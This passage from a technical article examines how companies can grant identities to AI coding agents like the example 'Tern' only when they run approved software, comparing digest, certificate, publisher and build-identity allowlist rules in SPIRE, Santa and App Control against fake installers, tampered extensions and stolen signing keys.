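This is a demonstration, and Teleport lets administrators add conditions on other properties. The easiest improvement is to name Tern's repository and release workflow in full. One of SPIRL's examples does this, with a subject that ends in `release.yaml@refs/heads/main`. SPIRL also warns against accepting every subject from GitHub, because a workflow in any GitHub organization could then sign an acceptable image.

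### Exemptions, caches and outages

Clusters often run some unsigned images, such as a small logging program from an outside supplier. SPIRE's strict failure rule would deny them an identity, so the verifier has a skip list. The verifier doesn't check images on this list and returns no signature selectors for them. The daemon still has the ordinary selectors, such as the namespace and service account. A skipped image therefore can't match an entry that also requires a signature selector, but it would get the identity from an entry that names only a namespace and service account and relies on the verifier to reject bad images.

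Administrators can also turn off individual checks. With `IgnoreTlog`, SPIRE doesn't require a log entry, and with `IgnoreAttestations`, it doesn't verify attestations such as provenance statements.

SPIRE caches verification results so that it doesn't contact the registry and Rekor each time a program asks for a credential. The bytes behind a digest can't change, so a cached result stays correct about the image, but it can become outdated if the company stops trusting the signer. The documentation on pkg.go.dev lists no expiry time for SPIRE's cache, so an administrator who removes a signer should probably restart the daemons. SPIRL keeps successful results for five minutes and never caches failures, which limits how long a change takes to apply.

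Even with a cache, the check makes issuance depend on more services. If the registry is down when Tern starts on a new machine, the daemon can't fetch Tern's signatures. A change in signature format can also make the check fail. Chainguard, which publishes container images, plans to move its signatures to a new Sigstore format on December 15, 2026, and tells users to upgrade to Cosign 3.1.1. A daemon with an older verifier might start rejecting genuine images.

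### Admission control

In Upton's demonstration, the malicious container ran, although it got no credential. An admission controller, which accepts or rejects each request to deploy something on a Kubernetes cluster, can stop such a container from starting. Kubernetes doesn't verify images on its own and will run any image it is given, even one that someone swapped after the build, as Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* explains.

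Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes one such component, which verifies signatures and attestations much as an issuer does. It also resolves tags to digests, so moving a tag after approval doesn't change which image runs. By default, it checks only namespaces that an administrator has labelled, so a new namespace without the label is unprotected. Administrators can reverse this default and can also exempt unsigned images.

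An admission controller normally checks an image once, at deployment. If the company stops trusting Fernhill's signer a week later, a copy of Tern that is already running keeps running. An identity issuer can check again when Tern next requests a credential, and a refusal would cut off Tern's access once its current credential expired. But SPIRE may not check at every renewal, because it delivers certificates over a stream that the program can keep open. It might not attest a long-running process again until the process reconnects.

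Admission controllers can cache the results of signature checks. Sysdig's *Image Signature Validation Policy* describes a 15-minute cache that holds rejections as well as approvals, so a team that has just signed a rejected image may have to wait before deploying it.

Even with admission control, the issuer still has to deny the coding agent's identity to other approved images, such as Fernhill's photo editor.

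### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google combined admission and identity at very large scale before AI agents were common. In a white paper, Google (2019) described Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks software that runs on Borg, Google's internal container scheduler. Google wanted to prevent any one employee, or someone using that employee's stolen credentials, from deploying code that could read user data.

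Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that each service has a policy specifying what code and configuration may run under its identity. Borg's central controller, which is also the certificate authority, checks this policy before it starts a job or issues the job's identity certificate, even if the person who submitted the job is authorized to deploy the service. A job that fails the check normally doesn't run or receive a certificate.

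The default policy requires provenance that links the image to source code in Google's repository, where changes generally need a second engineer's approval. It applies the same rule to configuration, including command-line arguments. The Tern example lacks this check on configuration, so somebody could deploy the genuine image with a different startup command.

Google also rechecks running jobs at least once a day, in case a policy has changed. If a job no longer complies, Google notifies its owners but lets it keep running. In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the deployment check by giving a reason. The system then logs the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners.

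*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week. At first, Google only monitored violations of the provenance check, which left its operations team fixing problems instead of preventing them. New projects now typically start with enforcement. These are Google's own accounts, but they show that an organization can check provenance before granting identity at a scale far beyond what most companies need.

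A company that buys Tern would struggle to copy Google's policy in full. Google writes most of the code it runs and can require a review of each change, but Google Cloud says it often lacks the same control over changes by outside developers. The company can check that Fernhill's workflow built Tern, but it has to trust Fernhill's review of the source code.

### Red Hat's work on agent provenance

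Red Hat applies these methods to the descriptions agents give one another. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes an agent card that lists its skills and how to connect to it. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (May 2026) describes binding each card to a workload identity. When an agent starts, a helper container gets a certificate from SPIRE and signs the card with the certificate's key. A management program then checks that the signer has the expected namespace and service account. This prevents another workload from serving a copy of Tern's card under its own identity. However, if an attacker alters the card in the build system, the real Tern will serve the altered card and the check will pass.

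Red Hat's August post describes adding a Sigstore signature when the build job produces the card. The management program, Rossoctl, verifies the signature and log entry, compares the signer with the expected repository and workflow, and extracts the source commit. It still uses SPIRE to check that the right workload is serving the card.

Rossoctl has an audit mode that reports failures without blocking cards. With enforcement on, it rejects a card whose signature fails verification but still accepts a card with no Sigstore signature. Red Hat does this so that teams can migrate gradually. Until an administrator can require a signature, an attacker who can replace a card could supply an unsigned one and avoid the provenance check.

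The card's signature doesn't cover the agent's image, so the image needs its own signature. Red Hat describes a possible design in which SPIRE's attestors run in sequence, each using the previous one's verified results. One allowlist entry could then require the right namespace, a signed image and a valid card before SPIRE issued an identity. The SPIRE community is still exploring this, and Red Hat says the work is not part of its supported products. Even the full design would not confirm that an agent has the skills its card lists. Red Hat is addressing that problem in a separate project.

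## What should an allowlist entry name?

The entries so far have identified Tern by digest (the SPIRE entry on the laptop), by Fernhill's Team ID and Tern's signing identifier (the Mac requirement), and by build workflow (Teleport's rule). An entry can also use the fingerprint of one signing certificate. All of these can admit Tern 4.2, but they differ in what else they admit, who can expand what they admit without asking the company, and how often an administrator has to change them.

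### Four kinds of entry

An **exact digest** matches only one sequence of bytes. Neither Fernhill nor a thief can get a different file accepted under it, because nobody knows how to make one with the same SHA-256 digest. Only someone who can edit the list can allow another file, so the administrator has to add a digest for every release on every platform.

On a Mac, a code-directory hash is less strict than a digest of the whole file. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, the documentation for the execution-control tool Santa, explains that macOS checks pages against the code directory only as it loads them, so an altered file can still run if the altered pages never load. Santa therefore applies code-directory rules only to programs that run under the hardened runtime, where macOS kills a process that fails the check.

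A **certificate fingerprint** is the SHA-256 digest of the signing certificate, not of the program. The entry accepts everything signed with the matching private key, so anyone at Fernhill who can use that key can make the entry accept more programs. The administrator has to update the entry whenever the certificate changes. The sample certificate in Apple's *TN3161*, a technical note for developers, is valid for five years, but the note warns that developers can lose the private key when they move to a new Mac. Many teams rotate between several certificates, according to North Pole Security, so an entry with one fingerprint may reject a genuine release.

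An entry that names a **publisher plus program identifier** accepts every release the publisher signs under that identifier. Fernhill can widen the entry by signing another program as `com.fernhill.tern`. Quinn, an Apple engineer, writes in *Code Signing Identifiers Explained* that command-line tools often use their file name as the identifier, so Tern's might be just `tern`. Malicious code can put non-text bytes in the identifier, so the issuer should verify the publisher first.

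Whoever certifies the publisher's name can also cause this entry to allow more software. On a Mac, that is Apple. On Windows, a publisher rule matches a certificate authority and the company name in the signer's certificate, according to Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* (WDAC is the former name of App Control). If the authority certified a second company with the same name, that company's software would satisfy the publisher part of the rule. The entry needs updating only when one of the values it names changes.

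An entry that names a **build identity** accepts any binary that a particular workflow in a particular repository builds and signs. Anyone who can change the workflow or the source code it builds can widen what the entry accepts. The administrator updates the entry if Fernhill moves the repository or renames the workflow.

Administrators can also use patterns to make an entry match more build identities, as in Teleport's example rule. Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, the documentation for a Kubernetes admission controller, gives a much narrower example that fixes the repository and workflow file but accepts the main branch or any tag beginning with `v`.

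### One agent, five events

Suppose an issuer can evaluate all four kinds of entry, and an administrator wrote one of each for Tern 4.2. The build identity entry gives Tern's repository and workflow in full. Until now, Fernhill has signed all its software with one certificate. Bold in the table marks a wrong result.

| Event | Right result | Exact digest | Certificate fingerprint | Publisher and identifier | Build identity |
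|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernhill releases Tern 4.3 | Accept | **Refuse** | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Fernhill renews its certificate and re-signs 4.2 | Accept | **Refuse** | **Refuse** | Accept | Accept |
| Someone runs Tern 4.0, which has a known flaw | Refuse | Refuse | **Accept** | **Accept** | **Accept** |
| A thief signs malware with Fernhill's key | Refuse | Refuse | **Accept** | **Accept** | Refuse |
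| Fernhill's photo editor asks for the identity | Refuse | Refuse | **Accept** | Refuse | Refuse |

Tern 4.3, a routine release, has different bytes, so the digest entry blocks it until an administrator adds the new digest. The certificate, the publisher and identifier, and the workflow are unchanged, so the other entries allow 4.3 immediately, before anyone at the company has examined it.

When Fernhill renews its certificate and re-signs Tern, the new signature changes the file's SHA-256 digest even though the program's code is the same, so the file hash entry fails. An App Control hash rule would still match, because it uses the Authenticode hash. The certificate entry fails because the renewed certificate has a different fingerprint. The publisher entry still matches Fernhill's Team ID and Tern's identifier. On Windows, it could fail if Fernhill switched to another certificate authority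 or to an elliptic-curve key, which App Control's signer rules don't support. The build identity entry matches as long as the same workflow re-signs the file, since Sigstore issues a new certificate for every build.

**Vulnerable old version.** The digest entry refuses Tern 4.0 because its digest isn't on the list, but an old entry that an administrator had left in place would accept it. The other entries accept 4.0 even after a flaw is discovered, because Fernhill signed it with that certificate and under that identifier, and the release workflow built it.

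**Stolen signing key.** *Developer ID*, a post on Apple's developer forum, warns that anyone with access to a Developer ID signing identity can sign code as its owner. If a thief signs malware with Fernhill's key, the malware matches the certificate entry. It also matches the publisher entry, because the thief can give it Tern's identifier when signing. It doesn't match the digest entry, because its bytes differ from the approved binary's. It doesn't match the build identity entry either, because the stolen key doesn't let the thief get a GitHub token for Fernhill's workflow. If the thief took over the workflow instead, the malware would match the build identity entry. It would also match the certificate and publisher entries if the workflow could use Fernhill's signing key.

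The photo editor, another Fernhill program, has its own digest, identifier and repository, so three of the entries don't match it. The certificate entry does match it, because Fernhill signs both programs with the same certificate.

The certificate fingerprint gives the right result only for the routine release, so it is a poor basis for granting an identity and is more useful for blocking a certificate known to be stolen. The build identity gives the fewest wrong results in the table, but the table doesn't cover a hijacked workflow, and SPIRE's Unix attestor can't evaluate a build identity for a program on a laptop.

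### Who approves a new digest?

The digest entry's resistance to a stolen key depends on how new digests get onto the list. Suppose the company writes a job that downloads Fernhill's signed manifest every hour, verifies the signature and adds each digest it finds. The issuer then accepts a file $f$ if

$$H(f) \in L, \qquad L = \{\, d : d \text{ appears in a manifest with a valid Fernhill signature} \,\}.$$

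Although the list contains exact digests, anyone who can sign and publish a manifest can add to it. If a thief with the manifest key publishes a manifest that lists the malware's digest, the job will verify the manifest and add the digest, and the issuer will accept the malware.

This automated list still has some advantages over a publisher rule. The thief has to steal the key and also get the manifest to where the job looks for it. The company also has a record of every digest it accepted, and can delete one without blocking Fernhill's other releases.

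To restore the protection, a reviewer has to approve new digests using evidence that a thief can't produce with the stolen key. A valid signature isn't enough, and the automated job already checks for one. The reviewer could ask Fernhill, through a separate channel, whether it made the release. If the source code is available and always compiles to the same bytes, the company could build Tern itself and compare digests. It could also run the release on an isolated machine and watch for unexpected behaviour, although malware that waits before acting might pass.

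Large lists make this kind of review impossible. In April 2026, the design company Figma published an account of deploying Santa. A third-party summary, sysdesign-wiki, reports about 150 allow rules and roughly 80,000 exact-file rules generated automatically from 200 package rules. Nobody could have examined 80,000 files individually, so the exact-file rules presumably depend on trust in where the packages came from. But a list of agents would be far shorter.

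The reviewer also needs to be the right person. In Santa's Standalone mode, a user can approve an unknown program with a fingerprint, security key or password, and Santa then creates a local rule for it. This is convenient, but a developer who mistook malware for Tern could approve the malware.

### Minimum versions and other combined rules

A rule can require several properties at once. For Tern, a useful combination is

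$$\text{publisher} = \text{Fernhill} \;\wedge\; \text{identifier} = \text{Tern} \;\wedge\; \text{version} \geq 4.2.$$

An entry that sets a minimum version can accept version 4.3 without any change to the list and still refuse 4.0. The administrator raises the minimum only when someone finds a flaw in a version the entry still allows. Microsoft cites BGInfo, a small Windows utility, as an example of this problem. It recommends blocking the older versions, which have flaws that the latest version fixes.

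The rule is only as reliable as its source for the version number. On Windows, the number comes from the signed program file, as Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* explains for an older software-control feature. Malware on the laptop therefore can't relabel Tern 4.0 as 4.2 without breaking the signature. A minimum version protects against genuine old releases, but it doesn't stop a thief with Fernhill's key, who can sign malware as version 99.

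A Mac application keeps its version in its settings file, which the application's signature covers, as Apple's *TN3126* shows. A command-line program is a single file and may have no signed version number unless its developer embeds the settings in the executable, as Apple's *Code Signing Tasks* describes. The administrator should check whether Tern has a signed version number before planning a version rule for it.

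Santa's rule expressions have no version field, but they can test when the publisher signed the program:

```
target.signing_time >= timestamp('2025-05-31T00:00:00Z')
```

The publisher supplies `signing_time`. Santa also offers `secure_signing_time`, which comes from an independent timestamp authority and is better evidence of the date. Neither fully replaces a version number. Tern 4.0 would pass if Fernhill re-signed it after the cutoff, and so would malware signed today with a stolen key.

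On Linux, the Unix selectors in *Agent plugin* include no version. The `4.2` in `/opt/fernhill/tern-4.2/tern` is just part of a folder name, and an image tag such as `tern:4.2` isn't reliable evidence of the version either. A build identity can be more useful. If Fernhill's workflow runs from a source-code tag, GitHub's token includes that tag, and a pattern could accept only `v4.2` and later. Someone who can create tags in Fernhill's repository could still build old source code under a new tag.

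App Control has a trap for anyone who writes version rules. The same setting has opposite effects in allow and deny rules:

| Setting used alone | In an allow rule | In a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| `MinimumFileVersion` = 4.2 | Allows 4.2 and later | Blocks 4.2 and earlier |
| `MaximumFileVersion` = 4.2 | Allows 4.2 and earlier | Blocks 4.2 and later |

To block versions before 4.2, an administrator would set `MinimumFileVersion` in a deny rule to the last bad version. Setting it to 4.2 would also block the fixed release.

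Some combinations limit how an approved program starts. Santa's expressions can examine command-line arguments and environment variables. One of North Pole Security's examples blocks a program started with the `--inspect` option, and another blocks programs if a variable tells macOS to load extra libraries into them. These rules can detect the changed startup command that an image digest misses. They also slow down frequently used programs, because Santa can't reuse its earlier decisions.

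Extra conditions in an allowlist entry help only against an attacker who can't satisfy all of them. Requiring both Fernhill's publisher signature and its build identity forces an attacker to compromise two systems only if the build workflow can't access the publisher's signing key. If it can, taking over the workflow is enough to satisfy both conditions.

### Rule levels in App Control and Santa

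App Control and Santa are execution controls, but their rules offer most of the same choices.

| What the rule names | App Control | Santa |
|---|---|---|
| Exact build | Hash | CDHash or Binary |
| One signing certificate | LeafCertificate | Certificate |
| Publisher | Publisher | TeamID |
| Publisher and minimum version | SignedVersion | No direct equivalent |
| Publisher and program | FilePublisher, which adds a minimum version | SigningID, which includes the Team ID |
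| Build identity | None | None |

App Control also has broader rule levels. PcaCertificate usually allows files from every publisher certified by one intermediate authority. FileName matches the original name stored in the file, which any software author can set. FilePath allows files by location, but App Control checks by default that only administrators can write to that location. SPIRE's documentation describes no comparable check for its path selector.

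App Control blocks any program that matches a deny rule, even if a more specific rule allows it, according to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*. It then applies explicit allow rules. If no rule matches, the policy can still allow files installed by an approved installer or rated safe by Microsoft's cloud reputation service. App Control blocks everything else. An identity list shouldn't copy the installer and reputation options, because they admit programs that no administrator has named.

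Santa checks its rules in the order CDHash, Binary, SigningID, Certificate, TeamID, and the first match decides. If none matches, it considers any path rules and then its general mode, which can allow or block unknown programs. An administrator can therefore block all of Fernhill's software with a TeamID rule and make an exception for Tern with a SigningID rule. In App Control, a deny rule for Fernhill would block Tern too, so the administrator would write only an allow rule for Tern and let the default block cover Fernhill's other software.

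Santa's rule order could let malware run after a key theft. Suppose the company allows Tern by SigningID and blocks Fernhill's stolen certificate when it learns of the theft. Malware signed as Tern still runs, because Santa matches the SigningID rule before it reaches the Certificate rule. A TeamID block fails for the same reason, so the administrator has to change the SigningID rule itself. Santa also doesn't check for revocation when it applies a Certificate rule, so a rule that allows a certificate still works after the certificate is revoked.

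SPIRE entries can grant identities but not deny them, so an administrator who wants to exclude a program has to delete or narrow every entry that matches it.

Microsoft recommends making deny rules as specific as practical to avoid blocking too much. Its main example of an allow policy uses publisher rules for signed software and falls back to hashes for an unsigned internal application that rarely changes. The administrator first runs the policy in audit mode, which records what the policy would have blocked. North Pole Security advises care with TeamID rules because they cover so much. An identity list that covers only a few agents can be stricter.

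Santa version 2026.9 added a feature for AI agents that lets customers of Workshop, its commercial management product, label each run of Claude Code and every program it starts. Other rules can check for the label, so they could treat a command differently when an agent started it, which a rule based only on a digest or a publisher's name cannot do.

### Exact digests or publisher rules?

Exact digests can be a good choice when an agent has dangerous permissions and changes slowly. Suppose a company runs a deployment agent that can alter its production systems, on one platform, with monthly releases. It has to approve only 12 digests a year, so someone can examine each release properly. A stolen publisher key won't be enough to get malware admitted, but each update has to wait for review.

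Publisher rules are easier to justify for a fleet that changes quickly. A company with 20 agents, three platforms and weekly releases would need to approve $20 \times 3 \times 52 = 3{,}120$ digests a year. It would almost certainly automate the approvals, which would bring back most of the weakness of relying on a signing key and leave the company with a large list to maintain. Slow approvals would also keep people on older versions for longer. A rule that names the publisher, program and minimum version avoids this work, but the company depends on every publisher to protect its signing keys.

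The choice depends most on whether the company can review new releases without relying on the publisher's signature. If it can't, an exact-digest list offers little extra protection against a stolen key. The choice also depends on how much damage a thief could do with the agent's identity before anyone noticed the theft, and on how long users can wait for an update. A publisher rule requires the publisher to sign a distinct identifier and, if the rule sets a minimum version, a version number. On Linux, SPIRE's lack of a publisher selector may rule out publisher rules unless the company writes its own plugin.

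A company can use both approaches by giving different agents different identities. Tern could receive its ordinary coding identity under a publisher rule, while the deployment agent's entry requires an approved digest. Someone with a stolen Fernhill key could then impersonate Tern but not the deployment agent. This protects production only if no one can use Tern's identity to reach it another way, such as by merging code that the company deploys automatically.

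## Which attacks does the check stop?

The protection depends on what the attacker can already do. The attacker considered here can place files on the developer's laptop and start processes under the developer's account, but does not control the kernel, the identity issuer (including its host daemon and allowlist) or a signing key that the allowlist accepts. This attacker can give a program any name, connect to the daemon's socket and sign code with their own key, but can't change what the kernel reports about a process or add their own program to the allowlist.

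Many recent attacks on developers begin from roughly this position. A malicious install command that a developer pastes into a terminal runs with the developer's permissions. In October 2026, a tampered extension for the code editor Cursor tried to set up remote access to its users' machines. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, a key step would have failed on most of those machines because it needed administrator rights. Malware that gets those rights, for instance because the developer typed an administrator password when prompted, may be able to take over the daemon. If it does, none of the refusals below can be relied on.

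| Attack | Step that refuses it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A fake agent installed in place of Tern | The issuer compares the program's digest or publisher with the entry | The entry names Tern's digest, or Fernhill and Tern's identifier together |
| The genuine Tern, altered on disk | The digest no longer matches, or the signature fails verification | The check covers the file that the attacker altered |
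| Unrelated malware that asks for Tern's credential | The issuer applies the same comparison to the process that the kernel names as the caller | Tern requests the credential itself, without a helper that other programs can also use |
| An unapproved agent that an employee installed | No entry matches, so the issuer grants nothing | The repository accepts no other kind of credential |

### Fake agents

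Attackers often distribute fake agents through search ads. Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Code install pages highlight rise of "InstallFix" attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Push Security found copies of Anthropic's installation page on lookalike domains. The links on these pages led to Anthropic's real site, and only the install commands were malicious. On Windows, the commands installed Amatera, which steals passwords and other stored data. Vincent and Rousseau tracked a similar campaign across 88 domains for the security company Straiker (*Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, 2026). Such ads were still appearing in November, when ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) described some that ran under the names of unrelated businesses, including a nutrition company.

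Suppose a developer follows a page like this for Tern, and the malware then requests the coding agent's identity from the issuer. A Mac rule that names Fernhill and Tern rejects the malware whether it is unsigned or signed by its author. A Linux entry with Tern's digest also rejects it in both cases.

The issuer can refuse malware an identity without recognizing it as malware. This helps against Straiker's campaign, in which the Windows command used `rundll32.exe`, a part of Windows, to load malicious code directly from the attackers' server. Tech Times' *Fake Claude Code Installers on 32 Live Sites Steal Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that the malware never wrote a file to the disk, so a scan of the victim's files might find nothing. An issuer that inspected the process would find a genuine Microsoft program, but it would still refuse the coding agent's identity because the allowlist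 entry names a different publisher. An issuer that accepted any valid signature would grant that identity.

Reports on these campaigns often leave out whether the malware was signed. Help Net Security's *Fake OpenAI Codex download tricks macOS users into installing malware* (2026) describes a native Mac program that the fake installer saved as `/tmp/helper`. The installer also stripped the file's extended attributes, where macOS records that a file came from the internet, presumably to prevent a Gatekeeper check at launch. Removing that record wouldn't affect an identity issuer, which reads the program's signature either way.

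Two cases involved signed or legitimate software. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that attackers spread Yoba through signed files. The issuer would refuse these files unless the signature came from the publisher named in the allowlist entry.

The other case was a fake extension for Moltbot, an open-source AI assistant. It installed ScreenConnect, a commercial remote-access program from ConnectWise. The security company Aikido found that the copy was legitimate software configured to connect to the attackers' server. A valid signature on it would identify ConnectWise, so the issuer would not issue it the coding agent's identity. A publisher rule fails only when malware has a valid signature from the approved publisher, and to get one the attacker must have compromised a signing key or build system.

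### Altered copies of genuine agents

An attacker can also modify Tern instead of replacing it. The digest and publisher checks catch changes to its native executable, even if the attacker re-signs the altered file with their own key.

In two documented attacks on coding tools, the attackers changed scripts instead of native executables. *Backdooring the IDE* (Boychenko, 2025) describes three npm packages that offered cheap access to Cursor. On Macs, they overwrote `main.js` in the installed editor and turned off automatic updates so that a clean release wouldn't replace it. SecurityWeek's *Malicious NPM Packages Target Cursor AI's macOS Users* reports more than 3,200 downloads in total, though not every download necessarily altered a copy of Cursor.

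Replacing `main.js` doesn't change the digest of the editor's main executable, so an issuer that hashed only that executable would accept the altered program. A Mac application's signature also covers its scripts, so an issuer could detect the change by having macOS validate the whole application on disk. A check limited to the running executable might miss it. On Linux, the company could install a script-based agent on a read-only volume that the developer's account can't change.

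The extension in the October 2026 attack was an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), Cursor's marketplace offered it under Anthropic's verified account for about 11 hours, and Cursor updates extensions automatically by default. Cursor reported in its *Security notice* that at most 5,000 users were affected.

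According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the attacker added code to the beginning of `extension.js`. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, even if the developer never opened Claude Code.

This attack apparently didn't involve a stolen code-signing key. An Anthropic employee said someone used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published. As of November 2, neither company had disclosed how this happened. The marketplace's verified account identified who was supposed to control uploads, which is weaker evidence than a publisher's signature on the file.

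The malicious script ran inside the editor, so the issuer's identity check would have identified the editor as the caller. The issuer would have refused the extension a credential if the allowlist approved only Anthropic's native `claude` program, but granted one if it approved the editor, because the editor's executable was genuine. Other ways of getting malicious code into an approved process cause the same problem.

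### Malware that requests Tern's credential

Malware can ask for Tern's credential without convincing the developer that it is Tern, but it fails the same comparison as a fake agent. It can't claim Tern's process ID as its own because the kernel supplies the ID to the daemon.

This protection can fail if another program collects the credential for the agent. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for SPIFFE* describes how a program can exchange a SPIFFE token for short-lived access to OpenAI's API. For Codex, the administrator arranges for the token to be written to a file and configures Codex to read it. The page also shows how to fetch a token with SPIRE's command-line tool. If a company used that tool to supply the file, the daemon would inspect the tool instead of Codex. An entry approving the tool's digest would then let any process that could run the tool obtain the token.

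The token file is a second weakness. OpenAI says that only the workload should be able to read it, which is practical on a server where the workload has its own user account. On the laptop, the malware and the agent share an account, so the malware can read the file too. OpenAI also allows programs that call the API to fetch the token directly from SPIFFE's interface, which avoids the file and lets the daemon inspect the program that will use the token.

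The documented malware mostly stole secrets that were already on the machine. Tech Times reports that Amatera searches more than 65 browsers and several password managers, including 1Password. StepSecurity reported that in May 2026 a compromised version of Nx Console, an editor extension with over 2.2 million installations, collected tokens and secrets for GitHub, npm, AWS and Kubernetes. Neither program needed to request a credential from an identity issuer. For now, the greater benefit of an issuer may be that the agent no longer needs a long-lived key on disk. The company still needs the check, because without it malware could request a credential instead of searching for one.

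### Agents that the company hasn't approved

Employees can install a genuine agent without asking anyone. Moltbot had more than 85,000 stars on GitHub by late January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026). It runs on the user's machine and can send messages and run commands. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of Moltbot installations that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. A configuration error made outside connections look local, which exposed API keys and private conversations.

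If an employee installs Moltbot on the laptop and it requests the coding agent's identity, the issuer refuses because the company's allowlist has no entry for Moltbot. The issuer refuses even if the program is unmodified and has a valid signature.

However, if the repository still accepts personal API keys, the employee can easily give the agent access by pasting one into Moltbot's settings. The repository will accept the key without checking with the issuer. Livingstone's *Announcing Keycard for Coding Agents* describes developers passing around login tokens and static keys just to get agents working. He is promoting a product that addresses this problem, but his description fits the widespread use of shared API keys. The company has to disable or restrict these other credentials before the issuer's refusal can protect the repository. Even then, an agent that can operate the employee's browser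 might use a session that is already logged in.

### Why paths and names are not enough

Checking only the file path or process name doesn't reliably stop any of the four attacks. A fake installer can put its program where Tern belongs, and an altered copy of Tern is already there. Unrelated malware can overwrite Tern's file or use the same process name. An employee can rename an unapproved agent. A path is better evidence only where the developer's account can't write to it.

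The malware in these cases often used familiar names. The fake Moltbot extension ran a file called `Code.exe`, the name of Visual Studio Code's Windows program. The tampered Claude Code extension tried to create a scheduled task on Windows called SysMon, the name of a Microsoft monitoring tool, and created a startup file with an Apple-style name on Macs. Trend Micro found a campaign that delivered the same malicious program under the names of more than 25 software brands. Its lures included supposedly leaked copies of Claude Code.

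MITRE ATT&CK recommends requiring signed binaries as a defense against programs that imitate a trusted name or location. For altered software, it recommends a stricter rule, which is to require a signature from the correct developer. An identity issuer needs the stricter rule in both cases.

### Copied credentials

The check controls which programs receive a credential, but it doesn't stop others from using a copy. Malware that the issuer has refused may still copy Tern's credential from memory. If the credential is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it, the repository cannot distinguish the malware's copy from the original.

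A short token lifetime limits how long malware can use a copied token, because the copy expires when the original does. The sample SPIFFE token in OpenAI's documentation lasts five minutes, so a copy made two minutes after issue would work for at most three. Exchanging the copy for an OpenAI access token doesn't extend this time, because the access token expires no later than the token exchanged for it.

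Culea proposes that tokens authorizing a single action last about a minute and that more general access tokens last about 15 minutes. His design gives local agents no refresh tokens, which a thief could otherwise use to keep obtaining new access.

These limits work best once the attacker has lost access to the laptop. While the malware is still running, it may be able to copy each new token as Tern receives it. A few minutes can also be long enough to do lasting damage. For example, if Tern is allowed to add access keys to the repository, the attacker could add one that still works after the token expires.

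The issuer can also limit where a token works. OpenAI recommends giving its tokens a dedicated audience, a field that names the service they are meant for. Another service that checks this field would reject a copied OpenAI token.

Proof of possession prevents a thief who finds a token, for example in a log file, from using it without the matching private key. The program holds the private key, and the issuer includes a digest $H(K)$ of the corresponding public key $K$ in the token. The program signs details of each request, such as the address and time, with the private key. The repository verifies the signature with $K$ and checks that the digest of $K$ matches the one in the token. SPIFFE's X.509 credentials provide similar protection because the program has to use its private key when it opens an encrypted connection. OpenAI's token exchange doesn't accept X.509 credentials, so its users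 have to rely more on short token lifetimes and narrow audiences.

On the laptop, the private key may be in the same memory as the token, and malware that copies both can sign requests until the credential expires. A security chip can prevent the malware from copying the key, but while the malware is on the laptop, it might still be able to use the chip to sign requests.

Another approach is to keep the real credential out of the agent's memory. Livingstone describes an optional gateway that gives the agent a substitute credential and exchanges it for the real one at each tool call. He says the substitute can't be used outside the context the gateway issued it for. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the announcement gives no test results.

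### Measured effects

No published study appears to measure how well identity checks for AI agents prevent attacks. The closest evidence concerns application allowlisting, which controls whether a program can run. Australia's Defence Signals Directorate judged that combining application allowlisting with patching applications, patching operating systems and restricting administrator rights would have stopped the techniques used in at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011. This was a retrospective judgement with no comparison group, and it doesn't separate the effect of allowlisting from that of the other three measures.

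Even a reliable figure for allowlisting wouldn't apply directly to identity checks, because malware that can't get an identity can still run and steal other secrets. The counts from the attacks on Cursor users don't give an estimate either, because they don't show how many victims used agents whose credentials an issuer could have withheld from the malware.

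## What happens when a signing key or build system is compromised?

If a thief steals Fernhill's key and uses it to sign malware under Tern's identifier, a publisher rule accepts the malware. In 2026, OpenAI twice had to assume that someone might be able to sign malware as Codex.

### OpenAI's two certificate replacements

The first case began with Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that Axios has over 100 million weekly downloads and that attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account in late March. On March 31, an automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the job had access to a certificate and notarization material for ChatGPT Desktop,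 the Codex app, Codex's command-line tool and Atlas. Notarization is Apple's automated malware scan and registration of software distributed outside its App Store. The certificate is public, so the danger was that the attackers had copied its private key.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of when the code ran and when the job received the certificate. It treated the certificate as compromised anyway. On April 10 it told users to update and said it would revoke the old certificate on May 8.

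OpenAI traced the problem to its signing job, which referred to an outside component by a movable tag instead of an exact version identifier, so the component could change without any edit to OpenAI's own files. The job also had no minimum age for new packages and accepted the malicious version while it was still new.

In the second case, in May, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and reached some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open. The attackers copied a limited amount of credential material. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products on macOS, Windows and iOS, so the company replaced its certificates again and scheduled the old Mac certificate to be revoked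 on June 12. OpenAI had started requiring a minimum age for packages after the Axios attack, but the two devices didn't have the new setting yet.

OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates in either case. It hired outside investigators both times, and its review of all notarizations under the old certificates found nothing unexpected. That review couldn't detect malware that a thief had signed but never submitted to Apple.

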